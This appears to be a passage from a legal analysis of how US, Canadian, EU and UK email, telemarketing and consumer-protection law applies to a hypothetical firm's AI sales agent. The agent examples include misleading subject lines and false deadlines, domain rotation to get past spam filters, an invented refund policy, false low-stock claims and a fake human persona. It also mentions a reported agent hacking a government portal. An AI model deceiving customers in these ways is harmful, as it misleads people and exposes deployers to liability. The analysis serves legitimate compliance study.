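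The Act describes implied knowledge as "knowledge fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances". A manager who tells the agent to make its emails look like replies has actual knowledge. The case is harder if the manager asked only for a high response rate and never looked at the resulting emails. Complaints from recipients, a sample that somebody read during testing or a vendor's warning could each support a finding of implied knowledge. A regulator might also rely on the agent's log, for instance if it shows that the agent had read a no-transfer notice on the page where it found an address. The old rule that a principal is presumed to know what its agent knows does not apply directly, because the software is not a legal agent, but a log in Northgate's possession is still one of the circumstances relevant to the statutory test.

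Knowledge also affects the remedy. A state attorney general must show actual or implied knowledge to recover damages for any violation. The FTC Act similarly requires knowledge for civil penalties, including knowledge that the conduct was unlawful. Neither the attorney general nor the FTC has to prove knowledge to get an order to stop the violations. So an honest deployer whose agent leaves out the postal address has still broken the Act, but if nobody could have known about the omission, the deployer is more likely to face an order than a large penalty.

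### Federal penalties and who can sue

The maximum civil penalty is $53,088 per email. It did not rise in 2026, because a government shutdown prevented the Bureau of Labor Statistics from producing the October 2025 price data needed for the inflation adjustment. Vought (2026) therefore told agencies in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* to keep using the 2025 amounts.

If all 20,000 of Northgate's emails broke the Act, the theoretical maximum penalty would be about $1.06 billion, but there is no reason to expect one that large. Verkada, which sells security cameras to businesses, agreed in 2024 to pay $2.95 million over its marketing emails. *Largest Email Marketing Fines on Record*, by Alaa, lists Commonwealth Bank's A$7.5 million fine as the largest worldwide.

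State attorneys general can sue for up to $250 an email, capped at $2 million unless the headers are false. For Northgate's 3,000 Californian recipients, that would be at most $750,000 before any tripling. Internet access providers that suffer harm can sue for up to $100 for each email with a false header and $25 for other violations. Recipients cannot sue under the Act, which is why class-action lawyers use state law.

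### State laws that survive

CAN-SPAM overrides state statutes that expressly regulate commercial email, except to the extent that they prohibit "falsity or deception" in any part of a message. It does not override general laws, such as contract and tort law, or state laws on fraud and computer crime. Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026) notes that federal law overrides California's outright ban on unsolicited advertising email. California's rules against misleading email still apply.

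Courts disagree about how serious a deception must be before a state may punish it. In *Gordon v. Virtumundo* (2009), a federal appeals court threw out claims under Washington's statute that rested on fanciful domain names (Inside Class Actions, *District Courts Appear Skeptical of CAN-SPAM Preemption and Constitutional Challenges to CEMA*, 2026). But in *Hypertouch v. ValueClick*, the California Court of Appeal let claims under the state's section 17529.5 go ahead. A technical fault that fools nobody is therefore a weak basis for a state claim, and a false statement in the subject line is a much stronger one.

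### California's section 17529.5

Section 17529.5, which Shouse Law reproduces, makes it unlawful to advertise in a commercial email sent from California or to a Californian address if the email uses another party's domain name without permission, has a falsified or misrepresented header, or has a subject line "that a person knows would be likely to mislead" a reasonable recipient about a material fact. The section applies to advertisers as well as senders, so Northgate could be liable for emails that a marketing firm's agent sent for it. A violation is also a misdemeanour.

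Lawyers for recipients often sue under this section. Crowell's *Report as Spam* (2025) reviewed more than 20 complaints from the previous 15 months, against retailers and providers of loans, tax support and insurance. Berlinger and Correa (2026), in *California's Anti-Spam law takes center stage*, describe a surge of class actions against companies across the country. The complaints allege misleading subject lines, display names that do not match the sending domain, and emails that fail the checks a receiving server uses to confirm where they came from. O'Brien (2026), in *'Spamvertising' class action targets J.G. Wentworth*, reported a new suit on 2 December.

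The plaintiffs contend that the section imposes strict liability. Berlinger and Correa describe it that way in their conclusion, while Crowell calls it the plaintiffs' theory. The text supports the theory better for domain names and headers than for subject lines, because liability for a subject line requires someone to know that it would mislead. If software wrote "Re: your order" and no human saw it, Northgate has a serious argument that no person knew it was misleading. The claimants would need evidence of what Northgate's staff had asked for or seen. The section does not mention implied knowledge, so knowledge could be harder to prove than under the federal Act.

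Two decisions also favor senders in disputes over headers. In *Kleffman v. Vonage* (2010), the California Supreme Court held that Vonage had not misrepresented its headers merely by sending advertisements from many odd-looking domain names that were accurate and traceable. Some AI sales tools similarly rotate domains to get past spam filters. In *Rosolowski v. Guthy-Renker*, the California Court of Appeal held that a header does not have to give the sender's official name, at least where the body makes clear who is writing. It also dismissed a complaint about subject lines that promised a free gift without saying that the recipient had to buy something.

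### Northgate's 3,000 Californian emails

Suppose that the agent puts a misleading subject line on all 3,000 emails to Californians, and that a manager knew. Damages are $1,000 for each unsolicited email:

3,000 × $1,000 = $3 million.

The section caps damages at $1 million "per incident", so whether the cap helps Northgate depends on what counts as an incident. In section 17529.1, the California Legislature defined an incident as a single transmission or delivery, to one recipient or many, of an unsolicited advertisement "containing substantially similar content".

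| How Northgate sent the 3,000 emails | Incidents | Maximum damages |
|---|---|---|
| One near-identical email in a single mailing | 1 | $1 million |
| Near-identical emails in three mailings of 1,000 | 3 | $3 million |
| A substantially different email to each person | 3,000 | $3 million |

Unlawful emails therefore cost a business less if they all use one template. The legislature wrote the cap for a sender who sends one advertisement to a long list, and a business whose AI agent tailors every email may lose the benefit of it. Northgate would argue that its emails were substantially similar because they made the same offer under the same kind of subject line. It would also have to persuade the court that thousands of separate sends amount to one transmission. That reading seems fair, since most bulk-email software sends each recipient a separate copy and the cap would otherwise rarely apply.

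These arguments would be awkward for both sides in a class action, because the claimants would want to argue that the emails are similar enough for one trial but different enough to avoid the cap, and Northgate would want to argue the reverse.

The $3 million total also depends on all 3,000 recipients being strangers. The article defines an unsolicited email as one to a person who neither agreed to receive advertising from the business nor has a "preexisting or current business relationship" with it. A past purchase creates that relationship, and so does an inquiry in which the person gave an email address. If 2,000 of the Californians were lapsed customers, only the other 1,000 could claim, and the total would fall to $1 million. Northgate should therefore keep records of who has bought from it. Most of the Californian risk comes from its agent's cold emails, even if the emails to lapsed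 customers contain the same misleading line. A court must also reduce the damages if Northgate had taken due care to prevent such emails.

### Washington after *Brown v. Old Navy*

Washington's Commercial Electronic Mail Act (CEMA) dates from 1998. In *Brown v. Old Navy*, decided on 17 April 2025, the state's supreme court answered a federal court's question about the statute's scope. The court held that CEMA prohibits "any" false or misleading information in a subject line, rejecting Old Navy's argument that the statute bans only subject lines that hide an email's commercial nature (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026). In their alert for defendants, Sheridan and colleagues complain that plaintiffs have stretched an anti-spam law to cover false-advertising claims.

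The decision exposed businesses to lawsuits over ordinary sales emails, with damages of $500 an email. A typical complaint concerns a subject line such as "Sale Ends Tonight" for a sale that continues after that night. Lawyers filed eight CEMA suits in the two decades before *Brown* and more than 100 in the 12 months after it, according to Cooley's *Washington’s CEMA Amendments Take Effect June 11* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *Washington Legislature Narrows State Anti-Spam Law After Retail Litigation Surge* (2026) puts the number of class actions at close to 200 by June 2026. Many plaintiffs argued that the sender's knowledge was irrelevant.

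Retailers asked federal judges to hold that CAN-SPAM overrides Washington's Commercial Electronic Mail Act, with little success. Faegre Drinker's *Federal Court Upholds Washington State Commercial Electronic Mail Act* describes *Ma v. Nike*, in which Judge Robart held on 14 January 2026 that CAN-SPAM does not override the state's ban on misleading subject lines. Another court rejected the same defence from Skechers on 19 May. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *No Easy Walkaway* (2026) adds that the Skechers plaintiffs also sued under the state's Consumer Protection Act, which they say allows triple damages and legal fees.

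Defendants have done better with an argument about standing, the rule that a claimant in federal court must have suffered a concrete injury. In *Montes v. Catalyst Brands*, a federal judge in eastern Washington found in December 2025 that a CEMA claimant had not alleged such an injury. The case is on appeal, and other judges have paused their cases until it is decided, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Washington's Courts and Legislature Are Pushing Back*. But a later ruling suggests that a misleading subject line may be injury enough, according to Inside Class Actions' *Washington Anti-Spam Law Decision Addresses Article III Standing in CEMA Cases* (2026). A defendant who wins on standing may still have to fight the claim in state court, where the federal rule does not apply.

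Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2274* (2026) has since softened the statute. It cut damages to recipients from $500 to $100 an email, or their actual loss if greater, and required actual or implied knowledge for subject-line claims. The bill applies these changes to every suit begun on or after 11 June 2026, even over emails sent before then, although Morgan Lewis describes them as not retroactive. Suits begun earlier remain under the former rules.

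Washington's statute still has no cap like California's. Cooley calculates that a campaign reaching a million Washington residents could cost $100 million. The statute also covers commercial email to existing customers, so Northgate's lapsed buyers could sue in Washington, though they probably could not in California. If 1,000 of them received a misleading subject line, the damages would be $100,000, down from $500,000 previously.

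The new knowledge requirement will matter most for agents that write their own deadlines. Northgate's agent might write "Last chance: offer ends Friday", then write the same thing the following week because few people ordered. No manager would have chosen to deceive anyone, but a court could infer knowledge from the firm's sales calendar, which would show that the offer never ended on a Friday.

### Countries that require consent first

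Canada's anti-spam legislation (CASL) requires a business to have consent before it sends a commercial electronic message, and the sender has to prove it. Consent can be express or implied. A purchase implies it for two years and an inquiry for six months, so Northgate could email a Canadian builder who last ordered in the spring. Publishing an address prominently can also imply consent, if the owner has not said that unsolicited messages are unwelcome and the message is relevant to the owner's work. An agent that gathers addresses would have to check both conditions for each person and keep a record.

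CASL protects business recipients as well as consumers. It exempts messages between organisations that already have a relationship, when the message concerns the recipient's activities, but it does not exempt cold approaches. The maximum penalty for a business is C$10 million per violation. Actual payments are far lower. SMTPedia, the email trade site that carries Alaa's ranking, reported in November 2026 that Pizza Hut Canada had paid C$500,000 to settle a case. Recipients cannot bring the kind of suits brought in the United States, because the government suspended CASL's private right of action in 2017, before it took effect.

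In the European Union, Article 13 of the ePrivacy Directive requires prior consent for marketing email to natural persons. Under an exception that lawyers call the soft opt-in, a business may email its own customers about similar products without fresh consent if it obtained the address during a sale and offered a chance to refuse, both then and in each email. The Directive lets each member state decide how to protect companies that receive marketing email. Germany generally requires prior express consent even for email to a business, while France allows email to a professional address without consent if it relates to the recipient's job and offers an opt-out.

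Britain's Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations 2003, or PECR, came from the same Directive. They require consent or a soft opt-in for marketing email to individuals, and they apply to a business that instigates an email as well as to one that transmits it. Northgate could email a limited company without consent if it identified itself and gave a valid address for opting out. But sole traders and many partnerships count as individuals, and a large share of builders are sole traders. An agent choosing recipients from a trade directory would have to distinguish a limited company, such as "Hughes Building Ltd", from a sole trader, such as "Dave Hughes, Builder", and the directory may not show which is which.

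The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 raises the maximum fine for getting this wrong from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

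## Checking whether the agent may call or text

An American business may email a stranger without asking first, but it usually needs consent before its AI agent phones the same person. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) sets two tests for a sales call. Under the voice rule, a call that uses "an artificial or prerecorded voice" needs the recipient's prior consent. Under the do-not-call rules, a business may not make sales calls to people who have put their numbers on a national registry or have told that business to stop. Northgate's 2,000 marketing calls must satisfy both tests.

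### Who may receive a call

The voice rule in the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment* covers calls to home lines and mobile phones, including a mobile that a builder uses only for work. The rule does not stop Northgate's agent from phoning an office landline, although a state law might.

The do-not-call rules protect residential numbers, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which writes the regulations under the Act, extends them to personal mobiles. A business may still call someone on the registry who invited the call or has an established business relationship with it. Under the FCC's regulations, a purchase creates such a relationship for 18 months, unless the customer asks the business to stop.

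| | Voice rule | Do-not-call rules |
|---|---|---|
| What makes the call lawful | Prior express consent | An invitation or an established relationship, unless the person has asked the business to stop |
| Calls needed before a recipient can sue | One | Two within 12 months |
| Damages per violation | $500, or the actual loss if greater | Up to $500, or the actual loss if greater |
| Maximum if the violation was wilful or knowing | Three times as much | Three times as much |
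| Due-care defence | No | Yes |

An existing relationship does not satisfy the voice rule. A Northgate salesperson can lawfully phone a builder who last ordered in the spring, even if the builder's mobile is on the registry. But if the AI agent makes the same call without the builder's prior agreement, Northgate owes $500. A firm that moves its call list from its sales staff to an AI agent can therefore make lawful calls unlawful, even if the pitch stays the same.

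### The cost of 2,000 calls

Suppose that all 2,000 of Northgate's calls went to mobiles or home lines, and that nobody had consented:

2,000 × $500 = $1 million.

If a court finds that Northgate broke the rule wilfully or knowingly, it may award up to $1,500 a call:

2,000 × $1,500 = $3 million.

The TCPA has no overall cap on liability, but the amount Northgate owes depends on which phones the agent called and how often. If 600 of the calls went to office landlines, the basic figure would fall to $700,000. If the agent called each person only once, nobody could sue under the do-not-call rules.

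These sums do not depend on what the agent said on each call. Differences in what it said would also be a weak defence to a class action, because each claimant has to prove much the same facts, namely that Northgate made the call, that the voice was artificial and that the number was protected. Northgate would have a stronger defence if it showed that only some recipients had consented.

### The FCC's ruling on AI voices

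The TCPA does not define "artificial". In February 2024, weeks after a cloned voice of President Biden urged New Hampshire voters to skip a primary election, the FCC ruled that the word covers AI-generated voices. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) explains that these voices are artificial because no person is speaking. It also rejects any exception for technology that claims to provide the equivalent of a live agent.

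The FCC relied partly on its own 2020 ruling about soundboards, software that lets a human operator play recorded clips during a call. That ruling held that the statute still covers such a call even though a person chooses the clips. The FCC thought the same reasoning applied to AI. No company or state official who commented on the issue opposed its conclusions.

Under the FCC's regulations, Northgate needs written consent to make a sales call in an AI voice. The agent must say at the start which business is responsible for the call, and must offer a way to opt out. These rules apply only to calls Northgate makes, so they do not apply when a builder phones Northgate and the agent answers.

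### *McLaughlin* and the FCC's authority

Many federal courts used to treat the FCC's readings of the TCPA as binding. The Supreme Court ended that practice on 20 June 2025 in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a case about advertising by fax. The Court held by six votes to three that district courts must interpret the statute themselves, while giving the agency's interpretation "appropriate respect", according to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*. The dispute was over the Hobbs Act, under which appeals courts hear direct challenges to certain agency orders. That Act does not stop a district court from deciding in a later lawsuit that the agency was wrong, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That District Courts Are Not Bound By Agency Interpretations* (2025).

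The FCC's written consent requirement has already failed this kind of review. According to Kelley Drye, a federal judge in Maryland rejected it in March 2026 in *Bradley v. DentalPlans.com*. The judge called the FCC's interpretation reasonable but said Congress had required only "prior express consent". The plaintiff had given that consent by agreeing to receive calls when she signed up for a dental plan by phone. The judge then decertified the class, so the case could no longer proceed on behalf of everyone the company had called.

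Suppose a builder tells the staff at Northgate's trade counter, "Ring me when you have a deal on plasterboard." That might be enough for the Maryland judge, but it would not satisfy the FCC's regulation. The builder could also object that he was inviting Northgate's staff to call and never mentioned software. Other courts may not follow *Bradley*, so Northgate would be wise to get written consent that mentions an AI voice.

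### Whether a conversational voice is artificial

Since *McLaughlin*, Northgate can also ask a judge to disregard the ruling on AI voices. It would argue that Congress was worried in 1991 about machines that played a message to whoever answered. It would say an AI agent that listens, answers questions and hangs up when told to is more like a salesperson, and Congress left calls by salespeople to the do-not-call rules. The provision on home lines applies to an artificial voice used "to deliver a message", which sounds like a one-way announcement.

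The statute's wording mostly goes against this argument. "Artificial" describes the voice, and a synthetic voice is still artificial if it can answer questions. Congress also wrote "artificial or prerecorded", so "artificial" presumably covers some voices that are not recordings, most obviously speech that a machine generates during the call. Speech synthesisers already existed in 1991. Many of Northgate's calls would go to mobiles, and the provision on mobiles does not contain the phrase "to deliver a message".

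The FCC also cited *Trim v. Reward Zone* (2023), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, described an artificial voice as including one "originated by artificial intelligence". That case concerned text messages, so the court did not have to decide how the rule applies to AI calls. Still, a judge who ignored the FCC and relied on a 1991 dictionary would probably reach the FCC's conclusion, so it would be risky for Northgate to plan its calls around the opposite view.

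Northgate may have a better argument if a person starts the call. In January 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled in *Howard v. Republican National Committee* that the voice rule governs how a call begins and does not cover a recording that the recipient later chooses to play. Suppose a Northgate employee calls the builder and asks whether the automated assistant may take over. If the builder agrees, Northgate can rely on *Howard*, and probably on oral consent as well. If the employee transfers the call without asking, the builder has made no such choice. Judge Rawlinson dissented, reasoning that the statute bans "any call" using an artificial voice, however the call begins, and a court outside the Ninth Circuit could agree with her.

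### Text messages

Northgate might prefer its agent to send texts. A written text does not use an artificial voice, because "voice" in the TCPA means audible sound, as the Ninth Circuit confirmed in *Howard*. The Act separately restricts autodialers, but it defines them as equipment that can store or produce numbers "using a random or sequential number generator". An agent that texts people on Northgate's customer list probably does not fit that definition. The main federal risk for texts therefore comes from the do-not-call rules. Section 227(c)(5) of the Act lets people sue under those rules only if they have received more than one "telephone call".

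Federal appeals courts disagree on whether a text is a call. In *Howard*, the plaintiff sued the Republican National Committee over a text with a video that downloaded automatically to the phone. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Ninth Circuit Holds that Texts Are “Calls” Under the TCPA* (2026) reports that the court defined a call as an attempt to communicate by telephone, which easily includes a text. The committee still won because the plaintiff had to press play to hear the recorded voice.

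On 14 July 2026 the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, decided *Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services*. Blackstone had allegedly texted advertisements for home sleep tests to people who were on the registry or had replied "STOP". The court dismissed their claims. According to Cooley's *Seventh Circuit Holds Texts Not ‘Telephone Calls’ Under Key TCPA Provision*, the court reasoned that in 1991 a telephone was an instrument for reproducing sounds at a distance, and a text reproduces no sound. The court also noted that Congress used the broader term "telephone solicitation" elsewhere in the same section.

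*Howard* concerned the restrictions on automated calls in section 227(b), and *Steidinger* concerned the right to sue over do-not-call violations in section 227(c)(5), so the two decisions do not strictly conflict. Their reasoning is harder to reconcile, because if "call" includes texts in one part of a statute, it would normally include them in another.

The Seventh Circuit's point about "telephone solicitation" seems more persuasive. The Act defines that term as a telephone "call or message", which suggests that Congress mentioned messages when it meant to include them. The result is awkward, though, because a business can break the do-not-call rules by text and the recipient cannot sue under them.

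Lawyers also disagree about how secure *Howard* is after *McLaughlin*. Troutman Pepper Locke emphasise that the Ninth Circuit relied on the statute's plain language and not on the FCC, while Cooley describes the decision as relying on agency interpretations and context. If Cooley is right, *Howard* will be easier to challenge.

District courts were divided before *Steidinger* and remain so outside the Seventh Circuit. Hogan Lovells' *District courts increasingly divided on whether the TCPA allows do-not-call claims* found that several courts in Georgia and Florida had rejected claims over texts, while courts in the Fifth and Ninth Circuits had allowed them. One Florida judge inferred that "telephone call" excludes texts because Congress used the words "text message" in later amendments to the TCPA. Kilpatrick Townsend's *TCPA* (2025) describes a contrary decision, *Mujahid v. Newity*, in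 which an Illinois judge relied on dictionaries and the Act's purpose to hold that a text is a telephone call. *Steidinger* now governs the question there.

WilmerHale's *Seventh Circuit Rules that Text Messages are not Telephone Calls* (2026) calls *Steidinger* the first appellate decision on section 227(c)(5) since *McLaughlin*, and no second one appears to have followed. The next may come from the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Georgia and Florida. One of the Georgia cases, *Radvansky v. Kendo Holdings*, was on appeal there in March, according to Faegre Drinker's *Courts in Eleventh Circuit Find No Private Right of Action Under 227(c)* (2026). Businesses elsewhere continue to argue that texts are not "phone calls", as Zillow did in October when it asked a court to dismiss a Californian's class action (Law360's *Zillow Seeks Dismissal Of Fresh TCPA Class Action Over Texts*).

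For now, the outcome can depend on where people sue. Suppose Northgate's agent sends two sales texts to each of 300 people who are on the registry and have never dealt with the firm. At $500 per text, the damages could reach $300,000. A federal court in Chicago would have to dismiss those claims, but one in Los Angeles would probably let them proceed.

*Steidinger* does not make unwanted texts lawful, even in the Seventh Circuit. Cooley points out that Indiana and Wisconsin apply their own do-not-call laws to texts. Holland & Knight (2026) adds that the ruling concerns only private lawsuits, so it leaves the FCC's enforcement powers in place.

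### Asking the agent to stop

A builder may tell the AI agent, "Don't call me again." Northgate must then put the number on its own do-not-call list, and an apology during the call isn't enough if the number stays on next week's calling list. The agent can easily fail at this, because it has to recognise the request in ordinary speech and record it where the dialling software will find it.

An FCC rule change effective 25 November 2026 lets callers designate one exclusive method for withdrawing consent, such as a key press or a web page, if they disclose it clearly, according to Wiley Rein's *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* (2026). Callers previously had to accept a withdrawal made in any reasonable way. Wiley Rein presents the change as part of a reform of informational calls, such as delivery updates. The separate duty to keep a do-not-call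 list still applies to sales calls. Northgate would be unwise to let its agent ignore a spoken refusal because the builder did not press a key.

### Calls that another firm makes

Northgate could hire a telemarketing firm to run the AI agent, but it might still be liable for the firm's calls. In *Krakauer v. Dish Network* (Wilkinson, 2019), the Fourth Circuit upheld a judgment of more than $61 million against the satellite television company Dish Network for calls made by one of its dealers, Satellite Systems Network (SSN).

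Thomas Krakauer put his number on the national do-not-call registry in 2003. When SSN began calling him in May 2009 to sell Dish's services, he complained to Dish, which added him to its own do-not-call list. He later sued on behalf of a class of 18,066 people in the same position. The jury awarded $400 a call, and the trial judge tripled that to $1,200 because Dish had acted wilfully. The total award implies about 51,000 calls.

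Dish's contract with SSN disclaimed any agency relationship, and Dish had told SSN to obey the law, but neither was enough to protect Dish from liability. The TCPA allows people to sue over do-not-call violations "by or on behalf of" a business, and the court applied ordinary agency law to interpret that phrase. Dish controlled much of SSN's business, including its technology and records, and let SSN use Dish's name and logo. Dish had also assured 46 state attorneys general that it had authority over its dealers' compliance. Witnesses testified that Dish knew of the violations, did nothing meaningful about them and profited from the sales. A jury could conclude from this evidence that SSN was Dish's legal agent and was acting within its authority. In Wilkinson's view, a firm that wants the benefits of using an independent contractor must actually use one.

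The opinion also makes it harder to argue that recipients suffered no real injury, an argument that has helped some defendants in email cases. Wilkinson compared an unwanted call to the intrusions on privacy at home that courts have long recognised, and found that a claimant who had received two such calls had suffered a concrete harm.

If Northgate runs the AI agent itself, a claimant does not need agency law to connect the firm to the calls. *Krakauer* is then more useful on wilfulness, which separates the $1 million example from the $3 million one. The trial judge tripled the damages for two independent reasons. The first was that the law attributes a legal agent's wilful acts to the principal, a rule that is hard to apply to software. The second was that Dish itself had been indifferent to continuing violations and had consciously disregarded the law. Carelessness alone would not have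 been enough, but even "a cursory investigation" would have revealed the problem.

A line in the AI agent's prompt telling it to call only people who have consented closely resembles Dish's instructions to SSN. Northgate's position would be stronger if it also checked the call records and acted on complaints. If builders complained for months and nobody adjusted the agent, a court could dismiss the instruction as "empty words", as the trial judge did with Dish's.

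Vendors can be liable too. After the false Biden calls, the League of Women Voters and three recipients sued Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the calls, and two companies that helped deliver them to nearly 10,000 voters. The companies argued that they had not initiated the calls. National Law Review's *NEW HAMPSHIRE DEEPFAKE SCANDAL TCPA LAWSUIT* (2025) reports that a federal judge in New Hampshire refused to dismiss the case in March 2025. The judge relied on the FCC's view that a company initiates a call if it physically places the call or is so involved that it should be responsible. One of the companies had allegedly helped refine the message and suggested a false opt-out number. A vendor that only supplies Northgate with a voice and a phone line has done much less, although claimants have also sued OpenAI and the messaging company Twilio.

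### Lawsuits over AI sales calls

Several class actions filed in 2026 concern the use of AI voices in ordinary selling. In July, Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls* reported a proposed class action in a Texas federal court against a Michigan law firm and two affiliates. The complaint alleges that they violated federal and Texas law by using AI-generated telemarketing to find clients for mass injury claims.

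Two suits from November involve the insurer Allstate, which has not been found liable in either. *Allstate Sued Over AI-Voice Insurance Sales Calls* (Levine, 2026) describes the complaint in *Baus v. Allstate Insurance Company*, filed in Washington State on 9 November. The plaintiff says he received a call at home in November 2022 from a voice that gave its name as "Lisa with Consumer Insurance Association" and offered savings on car insurance. An Allstate agency called back the same day. He says he asked the agency to stop but received three more calls. The agency later identified the company InboundCD as the source of its sales leads.

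InboundCD's lawyer reportedly accepts that the company called the plaintiff but denies that the voice was artificial or prerecorded. The plaintiff points to unnatural pauses, phrases that did not fit and questions repeated in identical words. Such clues will become rarer as synthetic voices improve, and claimants will need the caller's records to prove that a voice was artificial or prerecorded. The claim against Allstate also raises the *Krakauer* question, because the insurer, the agency and the lead company are separate businesses. The claimants will need evidence of what Allstate controlled and knew.

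*Fennessy v. The Allstate Corporation*, filed in Illinois on 17 November, may be mainly about consent. According to published summaries that Levine cites, the plaintiff received a voicemail in July 2026 from "Eliza with Allstate" about a quote the plaintiff had supposedly requested online. The plaintiff denies consenting. A business that buys leads often has only the seller's word that the person who filled in a web form owned the phone number. If Northgate bought a list of builders' mobiles, its agent could call every number as instructed, and Northgate could still owe $500 for each person who had never agreed.

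### Proposed rules on AI calls

The FCC's ruling requires consent for an artificial voice but does not require the caller to mention AI. A proposal the FCC published in September 2024 would define AI-generated calls and require callers to disclose them (FCC, 2024). According to Wiley Rein's *FCC Sets October Comment Deadlines on NPRM for AI-Generated Calls and Texts* (2024), businesses would also have to mention AI-generated content when they ask for consent, including consent to autodialled texts. The FCC does not appear to have adopted or withdrawn the proposal. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* lists a bill in Congress, H.R. 1027, that would require disclosure when a robocall uses AI to imitate a person and would increase some fines.

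The FCC has also considered loosening the consent rule for political callers. Swenson (2026), in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, reported in October that the Club for Growth, a conservative group, had asked the FCC to let political organisations make artificial-voice calls to mobiles without consent. Such a waiver would not help Northgate, whose calls are commercial.

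## Checking whether the message misleads consumers

Northgate may be legally allowed to contact a customer and still mislead them. In the United States, the main federal rule on misleading messages is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The rule covers emails, calls, texts and chat replies, whether the business is advertising or answering a question.

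Suppose Northgate's AI agent sends three messages that contain false information. It tells one customer that she has 60 days to return unopened goods, although the firm allows only 30. It tells another customer that only 12 pallets of plasterboard remain at the sale price, when the warehouse holds 400. It answers a complaint about damaged insulation as "Emma, Customer Care", although Northgate has no such employee.

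### Deception

A practice is deceptive under Section 5 if it meets three conditions:

- the business made a claim, left something out or otherwise gave customers an impression;
- the claim, omission or impression was likely to mislead customers acting reasonably in the circumstances;
- the point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what customers chose or did.

In *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, Mufarrige (2026), the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, explains materiality with the example of a car. A buyer needs to know the full price but not how the engine works.

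None of these conditions concerns what the business knew or intended. Section 5 exists to protect customers, who can lose as much from a business's honest mistake as from a lie. Courts therefore do not accept good faith as a defence to a deception claim, and showing that nobody had read the messages would not help Northgate. Intent matters much more when a claimant alleges fraud.

Northgate also cannot assume that Section 5 excludes its trade customers. Mufarrige cites *FTC v. Corpay*, a 2026 decision in which a federal appeals court found that a fuel-card company had violated the section. Corpay had falsely claimed that its customers, many of them businesses, would pay no transaction fees, and had not made it clear enough that a per-gallon discount was not guaranteed.

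The refund message meets all three conditions. Northgate made an express claim about its own policy, which a reasonable customer has no reason to doubt. The claim is material even if the customer had already bought the goods, because it affects when she returns them. If she waits until day 45, she gets no refund under Northgate's real policy. A link to the correct terms did not protect Air Canada from liability in *Moffatt*, and it probably would not protect Northgate.

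The FTC has challenged false assurances to customers before. Among other things, it alleged that the grocery delivery company Instacart falsely promised a "100% satisfaction guarantee". Instacart settled in December 2025 and agreed to refund $60 million, though the refunds were for subscriptions.

The FTC is unlikely to pursue Northgate over one wrong reply, because the Act allows it to bring a case only in the public interest and it usually looks for a pattern. But an AI agent can produce a pattern quickly, because if it misreads the returns policy for one customer, it may do the same for everyone who asks.

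The plasterboard message falsely claims a shortage, which matters to customers because a shortage is a reason to order now. Sales emails often warn of low stock, so a language model told to write a persuasive one may add a warning without checking the stock, even if no manager asked for it. A New York University study from May 2026 documented deceptive conduct by AI agents in simulated commerce, according to Forkast.

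Northgate could break the rule even if the number was right. The FTC expects a business to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, and an agent with no access to stock records has none. An accurate number can also mislead, for example if 12 pallets remain at the nearest depot and hundreds more are a day's drive away.

The signature is harder to judge. It implies that a person wrote the reply, which is false, and a reasonable customer would probably believe it. But the FTC would also have to show that this mattered to customers, and someone asking about opening hours probably does not care who answers. The signature is more likely to matter in the insulation complaint if "Emma" writes that she has studied the photographs and sees no fault, because the customer may drop the complaint believing that an experienced employee has looked at the evidence. If the customer asks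 whether Emma is a real person and the agent says yes, the question is evidence that the answer mattered.

### Unfairness

A practice can be unfair without misleading anyone. The FTC must show that the practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury.

Suppose that Northgate's agent wrongly rejects 200 valid refund requests worth $150 each:

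200 × $150 = $30,000.

Small losses to many people can add up to a substantial injury. Customers could reasonably avoid the loss if Northgate gave them an easy way to reach an employee, but not if every appeal went back to the same agent. Northgate would argue that the agent's quick replies and low cost outweigh the harm. But the FTC would be objecting that nobody checks the agent's refusals, so it seems fairer to compare Northgate's agent with the same agent plus a weekly review, which would keep most of those benefits.

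The FTC's current leaders take the requirement to weigh benefits seriously. In December 2025 they set aside an order against the AI writing service Rytr, partly because the original complaint had not accounted for the benefits of AI. Deception is the simpler claim for most bad messages, because the FTC does not have to prove an injury or weigh it against benefits. The false signature, for example, would rarely harm a customer enough to count as unfair.

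A first violation of Section 5 usually leads to an order to change the practice, sometimes with refunds. Large penalties become more likely if the business then breaks the order. Customers cannot sue under Section 5, but many states have consumer protection laws with similar tests that allow private lawsuits.

### Ferguson's remarks and FTC enforcement

On 25 September 2026, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson rejected the idea that AI agents act independently of the companies behind them. He was at a Reuters event in Austin, answering a question about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government health portal. Ferguson promised to resist "anthropomorphizing" such tools and compared an AI agent to a hammer, whose user "ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct", according to WCBM's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026). He said AI companies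 had announced that agents broke loose, but in many cases the audit trails (the agents' logs) showed that the agents had followed instructions from people.

These remarks describe an enforcement stance, not a rule, so they do not bind courts. They are consistent with what Ferguson told Congress in April. Koenig (2026), in *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*, reported that the FTC would use its existing powers against deceptive AI claims and AI-assisted fraud but did not want to regulate the whole technology.

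The hammer comparison only partly fits Northgate. Ferguson was describing agents that did what somebody had told them to, and nobody told Northgate's agent to invent a 60-day refund period. The FTC could still win that case, because a false statement can be deceptive even if nobody ordered it.

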